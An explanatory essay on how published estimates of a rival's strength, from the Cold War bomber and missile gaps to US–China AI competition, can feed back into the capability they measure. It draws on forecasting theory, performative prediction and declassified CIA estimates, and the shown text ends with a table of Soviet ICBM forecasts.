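# When published assessments of a rival's AI progress drive the progress they describe

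## What it means for an assessment to change what it assesses

Governments, think tanks, companies and professional forecasters try to find out how far other countries have got with weapons, industry and research. An assessment is any document that states or forecasts a rival country's capability, and the home country is the one whose institutions produce it. The best-known assessments date from the Cold War, when American estimates suggested first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Today the United States and China assess each other's progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

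Most people judge an assessment as they would a weather report, by whether it turned out right. But its readers include people who set budgets and write laws, and the rival's government watches what those people do. An assessment can therefore alter the capability that its authors were trying to measure. This takes five steps:

1. Analysts estimate the rival's capability, now or at some future date.
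2. Somebody publishes the estimate or leaks it.
3. The home country acts on it, by spending money or passing laws.
4. The rival's leaders see the estimate, or the action, and respond.
5. The rival's capability ends up at a different level from the one it would otherwise have reached.

When analysts in the home country next assess the rival, they record its new level of progress. They can't tell from the figure alone that their earlier work helped to produce it.

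### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The standard name for a belief that brings about its own truth comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton describes an invented bank, the Last National, which is sound in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. No bank holds enough cash to repay everybody at once, so when enough customers believe the rumour and try to withdraw their money, the bank fails, and whoever started the rumour can cite the collapse as proof. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. He also briefly describes, without a historical case, two nations that both think war inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war. A footnote covers the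 opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people change their behaviour in response to it.

Merton kept the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that starts out false and becomes true. Estimates of a rival's strength are rarely so clear-cut, so it is more useful to call a forecast self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the outcome away. Suppose a country would have built 100 missiles, and its opponent publishes an estimate of 500. If the opponent's reaction frightens the country into building 150, the forecast was self-fulfilling, though still far too high. If the alarmed opponent instead cuts off a vital material and the country can build only 60, the forecast was self-defeating.

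In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs describes the process as a causal chain in which X believes that Y has some quality, X acts on that belief, and the action causes Y to acquire the quality. He adds the condition that Y would have turned out differently had X believed something else, since otherwise X may simply have been right. Y need not share the belief or even know of it, he notes. Police who believe a crowd is a violent mob may attack it, and the crowd fights back because of the attack, whether or not it knows what the police believed. Similarly, a government can respond to a foreign estimate it has never read by reacting to aircraft that were built partly because of that estimate.

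### Whose progress speeds up

An assessment may speed up AI progress in the home country, in the rival, or in both, and writers on arms races often don't distinguish these three effects.

The American atomic bomb is a case in which fear of a rival's progress sped up the home country. The scientists who pressed for the bomb feared that Germany would build one first. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The American programme also helped the Soviet Union, which nobody had been worrying about, because it stole American secrets and built its own bomb sooner than it could have done alone. None of these effects made the original assessment of Germany more accurate.

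The rival might speed up alone if a published ranking placed it humiliatingly far behind and its government responded by spending heavily while readers at home relaxed. In the usual picture of an arms race, both speed up, because the home country buys weapons to meet the threat it has read about and the rival buys more in response. Strategists call this the action-reaction thesis, which holds that each side's actual or expected arms cause the other's arms decisions.

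An assessment drives the progress it describes only if the rival speeds up, alone or along with the home country. This is easy to miss because the home country's budgets and laws are well documented in public. A reader who has seen good evidence that an alarming estimate led to American spending may think the whole loop has been shown, but that evidence goes only as far as step three.

An assessment can also slow the rival down. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorised locations. According to Wired-Gov's expert comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the aim is to hold back Chinese AI and give the United States more time. If such a policy works, those who warned of fast Chinese progress will have helped make their warning false. A forecast can also prove wrong because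 it speeds the rival up. If analysts dismiss a country as ten years behind, and this spurs its government to close the gap in five, they will have caused progress that they failed to predict.

### The threat as a given

*Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by Raymond Garthoff, a historian of Soviet affairs and former ambassador to Bulgaria, describes an assumption that analysts almost always made but almost never stated. The chapter appears in Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, the papers of a March 2001 conference held by the CIA and Princeton University on the agency's record in analysing the Soviet Union. Analysts took Soviet intentions and forces as "given", a fact that existed however well or badly they saw it. With rare exceptions, they did not consider that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. Nor did they see that their own assessments,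 by shaping American policy and forces, "would influence the nature and extent of the very threat we were assessing". Garthoff attributes this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive, which made a Soviet build-up seem to need no American provocation.

The assumption that the threat was fixed made overestimating it look inexpensive. Estimators often hedged towards the worst plausible case, describing the most the Soviet Union could do rather than what it would probably do. They reasoned that an underestimate could end in defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". Biggs finds the same reasoning behind many self-fulfilling beliefs: people act on thin evidence when waiting is dangerous and one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If the threat is fixed, the reasoning holds, and the home country wastes some money. If the rival reacts, some of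 that money also helps to increase the threat.

Garthoff's remark carries weight because he knew the estimates closely, but it is an argument about what analysts overlooked. In it he names no Soviet weapon that was built because of an American estimate. He also finds it hard to judge how the overestimates affected American programmes. Officials used the military estimates "very seriously" in making defence policy, he writes, but they did not generally design American forces to match Soviet ones. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA who commented on the chapter at Princeton, doubted that the agency's military intelligence had much overall influence on policy.

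### Who writes assessments and who reads them

Government analysts write intelligence estimates for government readers. The main American form is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the intelligence agencies on a question. From the 1950s to the 1970s, CIA staff drafted the NIEs on Soviet forces for ministers, generals and their staffs. For most of the 1950s they relied on figures from the army, navy and air force. An agency that disagreed could record a dissent. Garthoff explains that the armed services' intelligence chiefs fought hard over the wording because the numbers mattered for their own services' programmes.

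Such documents are secret, which complicates step two of the loop. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the statistics of predictions that influence what they predict, borrows from economics a distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events. An NIE fits neither category, because the public cannot read it but its few readers control the defence budget. An estimate is public enough for the loop once it reaches someone who can act on it.

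Ministries and think tanks write strategy documents for legislators, journalists and voters, usually with a policy in mind. A clear example is the American Defense Department's *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet that appeared in 1981 and then yearly from 1983 to 1990. Its makers drew on real intelligence, but Garthoff judges that they selected and embellished it to rally support for the American build-up. The booklet was meant to bring about step three, and anyone in Moscow could read it too.

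Rankings order countries, companies or products by score. Research groups and universities compile them, and their readers include investors, officials and the engineers whose work is ranked. In AI, one such group, Epoch AI, combines the results of 39 tests into a single index. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey for policymakers, uses the index to show how far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones. The report's text gives the lag as less than a year, but the chart's caption gives it as approximately one year, so a minister who read only one of them would get a slightly different estimate.

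A forecast estimates a rival's level of progress at a future date, and forecasters, companies and intelligence agencies all make them. Of the four kinds of assessment, forecasts are the most exposed to feedback, because the rival has time to react before the date arrives. Cold War analysts also found forecasting harder than counting what already existed. By Garthoff's account, American estimates of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s, but projections of future forces were persistently exaggerated. Rankings and intelligence estimates of present strength can have a similar effect to forecasts, because readers use them to make their own projections.

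### The vocabulary of AI

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, usually scored numerically, that people use to compare AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given moment, so "behind the frontier" means behind a moving point. Nobody has settled where the frontier begins. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, danger and the amount of computation used in training, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses capability alone, with a boundary that moves as the technology improves.

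An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anybody download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. The developer cannot take them back. Bengio and colleagues note that Chinese companies have become particularly important suppliers of such models. Foreign analysts can therefore test a copy of the rival's product themselves.

Computing power, or compute, means the chips, software and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require the seller to apply for a licence. American controls on AI began with chips. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes their spread to chipmaking machines, to computing that foreigners rent over the internet and, in 2026, to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic. But in December 2025 President Trump announced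 that Nvidia would be allowed to sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

### Four questions for every case

The claim that an assessment drove a rival's progress joins several smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Was there an estimate, with a date and a definite statement about the rival?
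2. Did it move decisions in the home country?
3. Did the rival know, of the estimate or of those decisions, and did it respond?
4. What else could explain the response?

Many estimates have too little influence on policy to change what they assess. In the 1950s American agencies greatly overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet and credited the Soviet navy with aircraft carriers it did not have. They also underestimated Soviet medium bombers. These errors caused no public quarrel, and Garthoff finds that none had an important influence on national policy.

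An assessment that comes before a policy decision did not necessarily cause it. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged a House panel to keep and tighten the export controls on China, and compared selling it advanced chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race. Six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). But one of those bills was introduced on 15 April, the day before Alperovitch spoke, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*. That bill would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report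 on how American chip controls have affected China, which is close to the third question.

Archival evidence indicates that Soviet officials had access to Western analysis. Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, found that a secret department of the Progress publishing house in Moscow translated Western studies of the Soviet economy for a restricted list of officials. By his rough count, Soviet specialists translated, summarised or reviewed more than 40 percent of the volumes on the Soviet economy published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Because Treml examined only economic studies, his work shows that a channel existed, but not whether missile estimates went through it or whether officials acted on what they read.

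The last question is the hardest, as Merton's own example shows. Economic historians have compared the American banks that failed in the 1930s with those that survived, including banks in the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting of the parable. They found that the two groups differed fundamentally before the runs began. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but Biggs reports little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. Somebody who knew only that a rumour had spread and a bank had then closed would have overestimated the rumour's effect.

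When a rival builds up after an alarming estimate, the estimate may not be the cause. MacEachin stressed at Princeton that Soviet policy also followed from internal politics that outsiders could not foresee, and a government may want better AI for its factories whatever a foreign think tank publishes. An assessment's effect depends on the no-publication baseline, the level the rival would have reached had nobody published the assessment. No one can observe this baseline, so analysts have to infer it from indirect evidence, such as the records of the rival's own decision-makers and the order in which they took their decisions.

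## A simple model of a forecast that changes its own outcome

A generation before American analysts began counting Soviet bombers, economists were debating whether any published estimate can come true if publishing it changes what it describes.

### Morgenstern's objection

In the 1920s, research institutes in the United States and Germany began to publish regular forecasts of the business cycle. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought they were wasting their time. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), which he wrote at Harvard and published in Austria in 1928, he argued that an economy is too complex to follow the regular patterns forecasters looked for. He also argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", as Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) recounts.

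Suppose forecasters announce that wheat will be expensive next year. Farmers plant more, and the price falls. A forecaster who expects this can announce a lower price instead, but then farmers plant less, and he has to allow for that too. Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do.

Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible in principle with the tools of economic theory and statistics. Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, a history of how Germans have checked their economic forecasts, writes that this idea shaped German economics for decades. Antholz also quotes a February 1928 forecast by the Berlin institute for business-cycle research, which suggested that the German economy might run more calmly over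 the next few years. The Great Depression began the following year. The failed forecast fits Morgenstern's conclusion but is poor evidence for his mechanism. Forecasts can fail simply because forecasters don't understand the economy, even if readers' reactions play no part.

### The replies of 1954

Two replies appeared in 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani and an article on election forecasts by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani introduced the distinction between private and public predictions, and asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their answer for the market in a single commodity. Suppliers decide how much to sell according to the price they expect, which depends partly on the published forecast P. The resulting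 price p is therefore a function of the forecast, p = R(P), where R is the response curve. A public prediction is correct if P = R(P). Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it comes true after everybody has read it and reacted.

Simon's election example can be drawn as a graph inside a square. The horizontal axis is the forecast share of the vote for a candidate, and the vertical axis is the share the candidate then wins, both from 0 to 100 percent. Forecast and result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve gives the result for each possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, so it starts on or above the diagonal, and it ends on the right edge, so it ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at least once, and any forecast where it does is self-consistent.

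The argument needs only two assumptions. The outcome must have a lower and an upper limit, so that the graph of outcome against forecast stays inside a square. The response must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose a candidate would win 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 adds a fifth of a point from people who like to back a winner. A forecast of 55 then produces a result of 56, while a forecast of 56.25 comes true. If voters rally to the loser instead, at the same rate, the forecast that comes true is about 54.2. Simon called these reactions the bandwagon and underdog effects. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about the strength of each effect. They trace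 the bandwagon effect to quick, rule-of-thumb judgement and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction. A forecaster who could predict the market privately could, in principle, predict it publicly too. Palacio-Vera thinks this demands a lot of the forecaster, who must know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. A half-believed forecast has a different self-consistent value from a fully believed one, so the right value can exist without anybody finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, questioned whether it always exists. In his model of trade under uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.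 A response that jumps at a threshold can also skip the point where forecast and outcome are equal, leaving no self-consistent forecast.

These results answer Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but his practical worry remains, since a forecaster who ignores the reaction will usually be wrong.

### The two-country version

The same reasoning works for two countries, with missiles or AI models in place of votes. Let E be the published estimate of the rival's level at some future date, and E0 the level that the home country's decision-makers expected before they read it. The home country changes its effort by k for each unit by which the estimate rises. The rival changes its own level by m for each unit of home effort. Multiplying the two gives the response strength, g = k × m, which is how far the rival's eventual level moves for each unit added to the estimate. So

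Outcome = B + g(E − E0)

where B is the no-publication baseline.

If B = 200 missiles, E0 = 100 and g = 0.5, the rival is on course for 200 missiles, the home country estimates 100, and each missile added to the estimate leads the rival to build half a missile more.

If analysts publish 200, their estimate exactly matches the rival's plans. But it is 100 above what readers believed, so the rival builds 50 more than it had planned and ends with 250. The analysts now appear to have underestimated the rival, and their superiors may tell them to aim higher next time.

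If the analysts publish a forecast of 300 missiles, the rival adds 100 and ends with 300. This is the self-consistent forecast. Anyone who checks it later will find no error, although the rival would have had only 200 missiles if the analysts had published nothing.

If they publish 500, the rival adds 200 and ends with 400. A later check would show the estimate as 100 too high, but it was 300 above the baseline. The rival's reaction reduced the apparent error by 200.

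The table gives the same calculation for a weaker response and for a negative one.

| Published estimate | Outcome, g = 0.5 | Outcome, g = 0.2 | Outcome, g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change in belief) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 250 | 220 | 150 |
| 300 | 300 | 240 | 100 |
| 500 | 400 | 280 | 0 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 300 | 225 | about 167 |

With g = 0.2 the rival hardly reacts, so an exaggerated forecast is easy to spot. If analysts publish a forecast of 500, the rival reaches only 280, so the forecast is 220 too high.

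A negative g means that the home country's effort holds the rival back, as export controls are supposed to do. Here k is positive and m is negative. If analysts correctly see the rival heading for 200 and publish that figure, the rival reaches only 150. The zero in the bottom right of the table appears because the formula is a straight line. No embargo is likely to reduce a large programme to nothing, so the formula is reasonable only for estimates fairly close to what people already believed.

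Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling depends on the value of the estimate as well as the sign of g. With g = 0.5, publishing 500 moves the rival towards 500, but publishing 200 moves the rival away from 200, which makes that forecast self-defeating in the sense used here.

### Why g is a product

The home country's budget alone is a poor guide to the response strength g, which is the product of k and m. Suppose k = 2 and m = 0.25, so the home country reacts strongly and the rival weakly. Raising the estimate from 100 to 300 then adds 400 units of home effort and 100 rival missiles. If instead k = 0.5 and m = 1, the same increase adds only 100 units of home effort but still adds 100 rival missiles. The response strength is 0.5 in both cases.

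If m is zero, the rival ends at its baseline no matter how much the home country spends in response to the estimate. Records of that spending are evidence only about k.

### When the response strength reaches one

As g rises towards 1, the slope of the response line approaches that of the diagonal, and the point where they cross moves further out. In the example, the self-consistent forecast is 300 at g = 0.5, 600 at g = 0.8 and 1,100 at g = 0.9. At g = 1 the two lines are parallel, and the rival ends 100 above whatever number analysts publish, so they would conclude each time that they had been too cautious. If the earlier belief was correct (B = E0), the two lines instead coincide at g = 1, and any published number comes true.

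Above 1, each missile added to the estimate produces more than one real missile. At g = 1.5, publishing 500 produces 800.

The 1954 argument guarantees a crossing only when the outcome has an upper limit, and a straight line has none. A real rival runs out of money, engineers or uranium. Its response then flattens, and the curve must meet the diagonal, possibly at a level that neither country would have chosen.

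The difference between weak and strong responses grows when assessments are repeated. Suppose analysts publish whatever level they found at the last count, and nothing else changes. With g = 0.5, starting from 200, they publish 200, then 250, 275 and 287.5, and the distance to 300 halves each time. With g = 1, they publish 200, 300, 400 and 500, and the estimates keep rising by 100 each time. In both cases the analysts honestly report the latest evidence.

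### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers also encountered this problem. Standard methods assume that data come from a fixed source that a model's predictions don't affect. This assumption fails when a bank charges risky borrowers more, because the higher rate makes them more likely to default. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proposed a framework called performative prediction, in which each choice of model produces its own data. They call the rule that links a model to its data a distribution map. It plays the same role as Grunberg and Modigliani's response curve, but describes a whole population instead of a single price.

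When a model's accuracy slips, engineers usually retrain it on newer data, much as analysts revise an estimate after the latest count. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the 2020 proof that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. How weak the response must be depends on how errors are scored. For squared error in the two-country formula, the condition is that g lies between −1 and 1, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by g, as in the sequence above.

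The framework also distinguishes two properties that the simple model does not. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that the first one produced. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because what people hear there never challenges what they believe. Without feedback, the best model is both stable and optimal. With feedback, a forecaster can reduce error either by learning about current conditions or by pushing events towards an outcome that is easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

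### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that self-consistent forecasts exist but did not explain how to find them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method, using calibration as the test of a good forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Perdomo proved that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the predictions influence the outcome, provided that the outcome stays within limits and the algorithm can observe many forecasts and their results. This holds even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, because the algorithm can choose at random between forecasts.

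The same paper gives an example of how poor such a forecast can be. Suppose an event either happens or doesn't. If the published probability is 50 percent or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher. If it is more than 50 percent, the true chance is one point lower. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more than 50 percent is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then has about a 50 percent chance either way, so the forecast is useless for predicting whether it will happen, and its average squared error is about 0.25. Publishing 0 percent gives the event a 1 percent chance, and publishing 100 percent gives it a 99 percent chance. Either forecast has an average squared error of only 0.01.

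Suppose the event is that a rival deploys a new weapon by a certain year. The calibrated forecaster leaves the outcome uncertain. The two forecasters with the best accuracy scores settle it with their forecasts, one by preventing the weapon and the other by bringing it about. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these two, so anyone designing scoring rules for such forecasts has to deal with that problem.

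Medicine has everyday versions of this problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, and the hospital's records will show that the model was right. The other predicts which discharged patients will soon return. If nurses follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, the records will show false alarms, and this model will look less accurate than the first.

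An accurate forecast can still do harm. In the two-country example with g = 0.5, publishing the self-consistent forecast of 300 produces no error but leads the rival to build 100 extra missiles. Publishing 200 produces an error of 50 and leads to 50 extra missiles. Saying nothing leads to no extra missiles, but the home country still expects 100 missiles when the rival will build 200, which may also be dangerous. When g is negative, publishing the self-consistent forecast of 167 leaves the rival with fewer missiles than silence would. Grunberg and Modigliani's solution gives the forecast that will come true if published, which is not necessarily the best one to publish.

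Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Khosrowi describes two attitudes to this influence and finds both inadequate. One welcomes influence when its results are good, but then a forecaster's values may affect the forecast and damage its credibility. The other tries to correct for influence, and so may lose the good that a prediction could do.

### What the model leaves out

The formula ignores time. A government takes time to turn an estimate into a budget, factories take longer to turn the budget into weapons, and the rival needs more years to respond. By then analysts will have published several more estimates, and the latest figure for the rival may reflect its reaction to a much older one. Delay can also prevent the system from reaching equilibrium. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by Rothschild that put public forecasts into a model of farm prices, in which supply reacts a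 season late. With perfect forecasts, the price swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts until it reached equilibrium, but with imperfect forecasts it never did. Weapons add another complication, because a country that has built missiles in response to a high estimate seldom scraps them when the next estimate is lower.

The formula also assumes a single audience, with one estimate and one k, but a legislature, an air force and an allied government may respond differently to the same estimate, or read competing ones. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, Morgenstern already saw that a forecaster with a monopoly has more influence than one among several. Some readers also react to what they think other readers will do. Palacio-Vera calls people who copy the crowd, as in a bank run, "trackers", and people who do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a traffic jam, "hermits". In his model,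 if nearly everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome in private.

The rival's leaders may also react to the estimate itself, before the home country has spent anything. We can add this direct response as a term, d, so that g = k × m + d.

Meanwhile, other causes move the baseline. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes caused by using a model from changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. Suppose that in the example a new factory raises the rival's baseline from 200 to 300 after analysts have published an estimate of 200. The rival ends with 350. Someone who knew the old baseline and attributed the whole increase to the estimate would calculate a response strength of 1.5 instead of the true 0.5, and would wrongly conclude that this was a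 runaway arms race.

Even with a fixed baseline, g would be hard to measure. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied almost the same formula, in which a prediction adds a fixed multiple of itself to the outcome. They found that this multiple generally can't be worked out from records of the facts about each case, the prediction and the result. If the prediction is determined entirely by the facts, the two always move together, and no amount of data will separate the prediction's effect from that of the facts. An intelligence estimate is close to this situation, because analysts raise it when they see new factories, and those factories also produce missiles.

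They found three solutions. The first is to add some randomness to the predictions, so that similar cases receive different ones. The second is to make predictions in steps, such as "high risk" and "low risk", because two nearly identical cases can then fall on opposite sides of a cutoff and be treated differently. The third is to use a prediction rule much more complicated than the process it describes, since its quirks then have effects that nothing else can explain. All three need many comparable cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention one such attempt, using a system that predicts which pupils across Wisconsin will drop out of school. A government has only one or two main rivals, publishes estimates a few times a decade, and would not agree to randomise them.

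A historian estimating g for a real pair of countries therefore has to study k and m separately, using budgets and meeting minutes for k and the rival's own decisions for m.

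## How the bomber gap and the missile gap were estimated, and what they led America to build

The American half of the loop is unusually well documented for the 1950s. The CIA has declassified many of the estimates, so historians can compare them with the weapons the United States bought and the weapons the Soviet Union actually had.

### Counting bombers at an air show

In the spring of 1954, American air attachés, the air force officers at the embassy in Moscow, watched from a distance as Soviet pilots rehearsed for the May Day air show. They reported 12 to 20 new long-range jet bombers, which the Americans called Bisons. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets would not fly every plane they had, and concluded that the factory had built 25 to 40. On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, the attachés counted successive formations of ten, nine and nine Bisons, and the Air Force again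 assumed that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan describing the Air Force's calculations, alongside CIA documents.

To forecast the future fleet, the Air Force studied the Fili factory in Moscow, which made all the Bisons. Analysts worked out its floor space from wartime German reconnaissance photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster at a known rate, and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. These assumptions led them to forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had separately found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States successfully, and analysts assumed that this was the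 Soviet aim. Because the two figures agreed, both looked more reliable than they were.

According to Garthoff, the estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers. The tanker forecast was even less accurate. In 1954 analysts expected 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in the air. It acquired about 70.

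The first serious challenge to the Air Force's Bison estimate came from CIA economists who knew Soviet factories well but knew little about aircraft. Ed Proctor's team was used to dating Soviet goods by their serial numbers, and applied the same approach to the numbers painted on the Bisons' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The tail numbers suggested batches of five, which halved the estimate. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh its other evidence.

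Meanwhile, the CIA had begun to photograph the Soviet Union from its new high-altitude spy plane, the U-2. The July 1956 flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, according to a history of the programme on the museum web page *Metz, France*. Garthoff credits the U-2 and other technical intelligence with deflating the bomber gap by 1958. Kaplan thinks the argument was still deadlocked in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Air Force could then drop its bomber forecast and keep its view of Soviet aims by supposing that Moscow had switched to missiles.

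### What the bomber estimates added

The first increase in American production seems to have come just before the July 1955 air display. After weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott sped up production of the B-52, the new American long-range bomber, by 35 percent. Time magazine reported that the Air Force would now have 500 B-52s by 1958 instead of 1959. The decision did not add to the total.

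Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force Secretary, opened hearings on air power on 16 April 1956. In all, 100 witnesses testified in 63 sessions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings*). General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on and might then feel it should attack (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). By June the administration had raised planned peak B-52 production to 20 a month, to be reached in early 1958, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1956). A year earlier Boeing had been building one a week.

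The Senate planned to add $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the plan "phony" and described the Bison as vastly inferior to the B-52, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary* in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Senators still voted nearly $1 billion more than the administration had asked for. A July 1956 article in the same archive gives two reasons for the vote. Democrats believed that the Soviets were building a huge lead in long-range bombers and wanted the money spent on B-52s, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had been quarreling fiercely in public, each arguing for its own expansion.

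The first U-2 photographs arrived within weeks of that vote. The White House used them to refuse Air Force requests for still more B-52s, but could not tell Congress why. The CIA issued lower Bison figures in November 1956 without naming their source, and the argument continued. The president and the Senate were now acting on different estimates, and senators could discuss only the less accurate one in public.

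Time's *Airplane Slowdown* reports that Wilson later stretched out B-52 production, partly so that the Air Force would receive more of an improved version. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists 555 B-52s in mid-1961 and 630 for the following year, compared with the 500 planned in 1955. The bomber gap clearly sped up B-52 production, but it is hard to say how many of the extra 130 planes it accounts for, because the fleet kept growing for four years after the estimates had collapsed.

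### From 500 missiles to 25

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in the 1950s there was no defence against it. Between 1954 and March 1957, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have its first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff judges this forecast fairly accurate. The Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on 4 October. In December a special National Intelligence Estimate projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviets actually had four.

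No solid evidence supported the figure of 500. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence carried it over from the bomber forecast and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

By the summer of 1958 American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and a long pause followed. In August 1959 the CIA reconvened the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts who had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and that only about ten missiles might be ready soon, but that there could be 400 to 500 by late 1962.

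The intelligence agencies drew different conclusions from this. The table gives the main forecasts, with the 1957 figures from Garthoff and the 1960 and 1961 figures from Bird and Bird. From February 1960 the analysts counted missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher cannot be fired.

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
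| December 1957, all agencies | up to 500 | none given |
| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, agreed range | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
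| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. Even the Army and Navy, whose forecasts were the most accurate, predicted more than twice the actual number for 1963.

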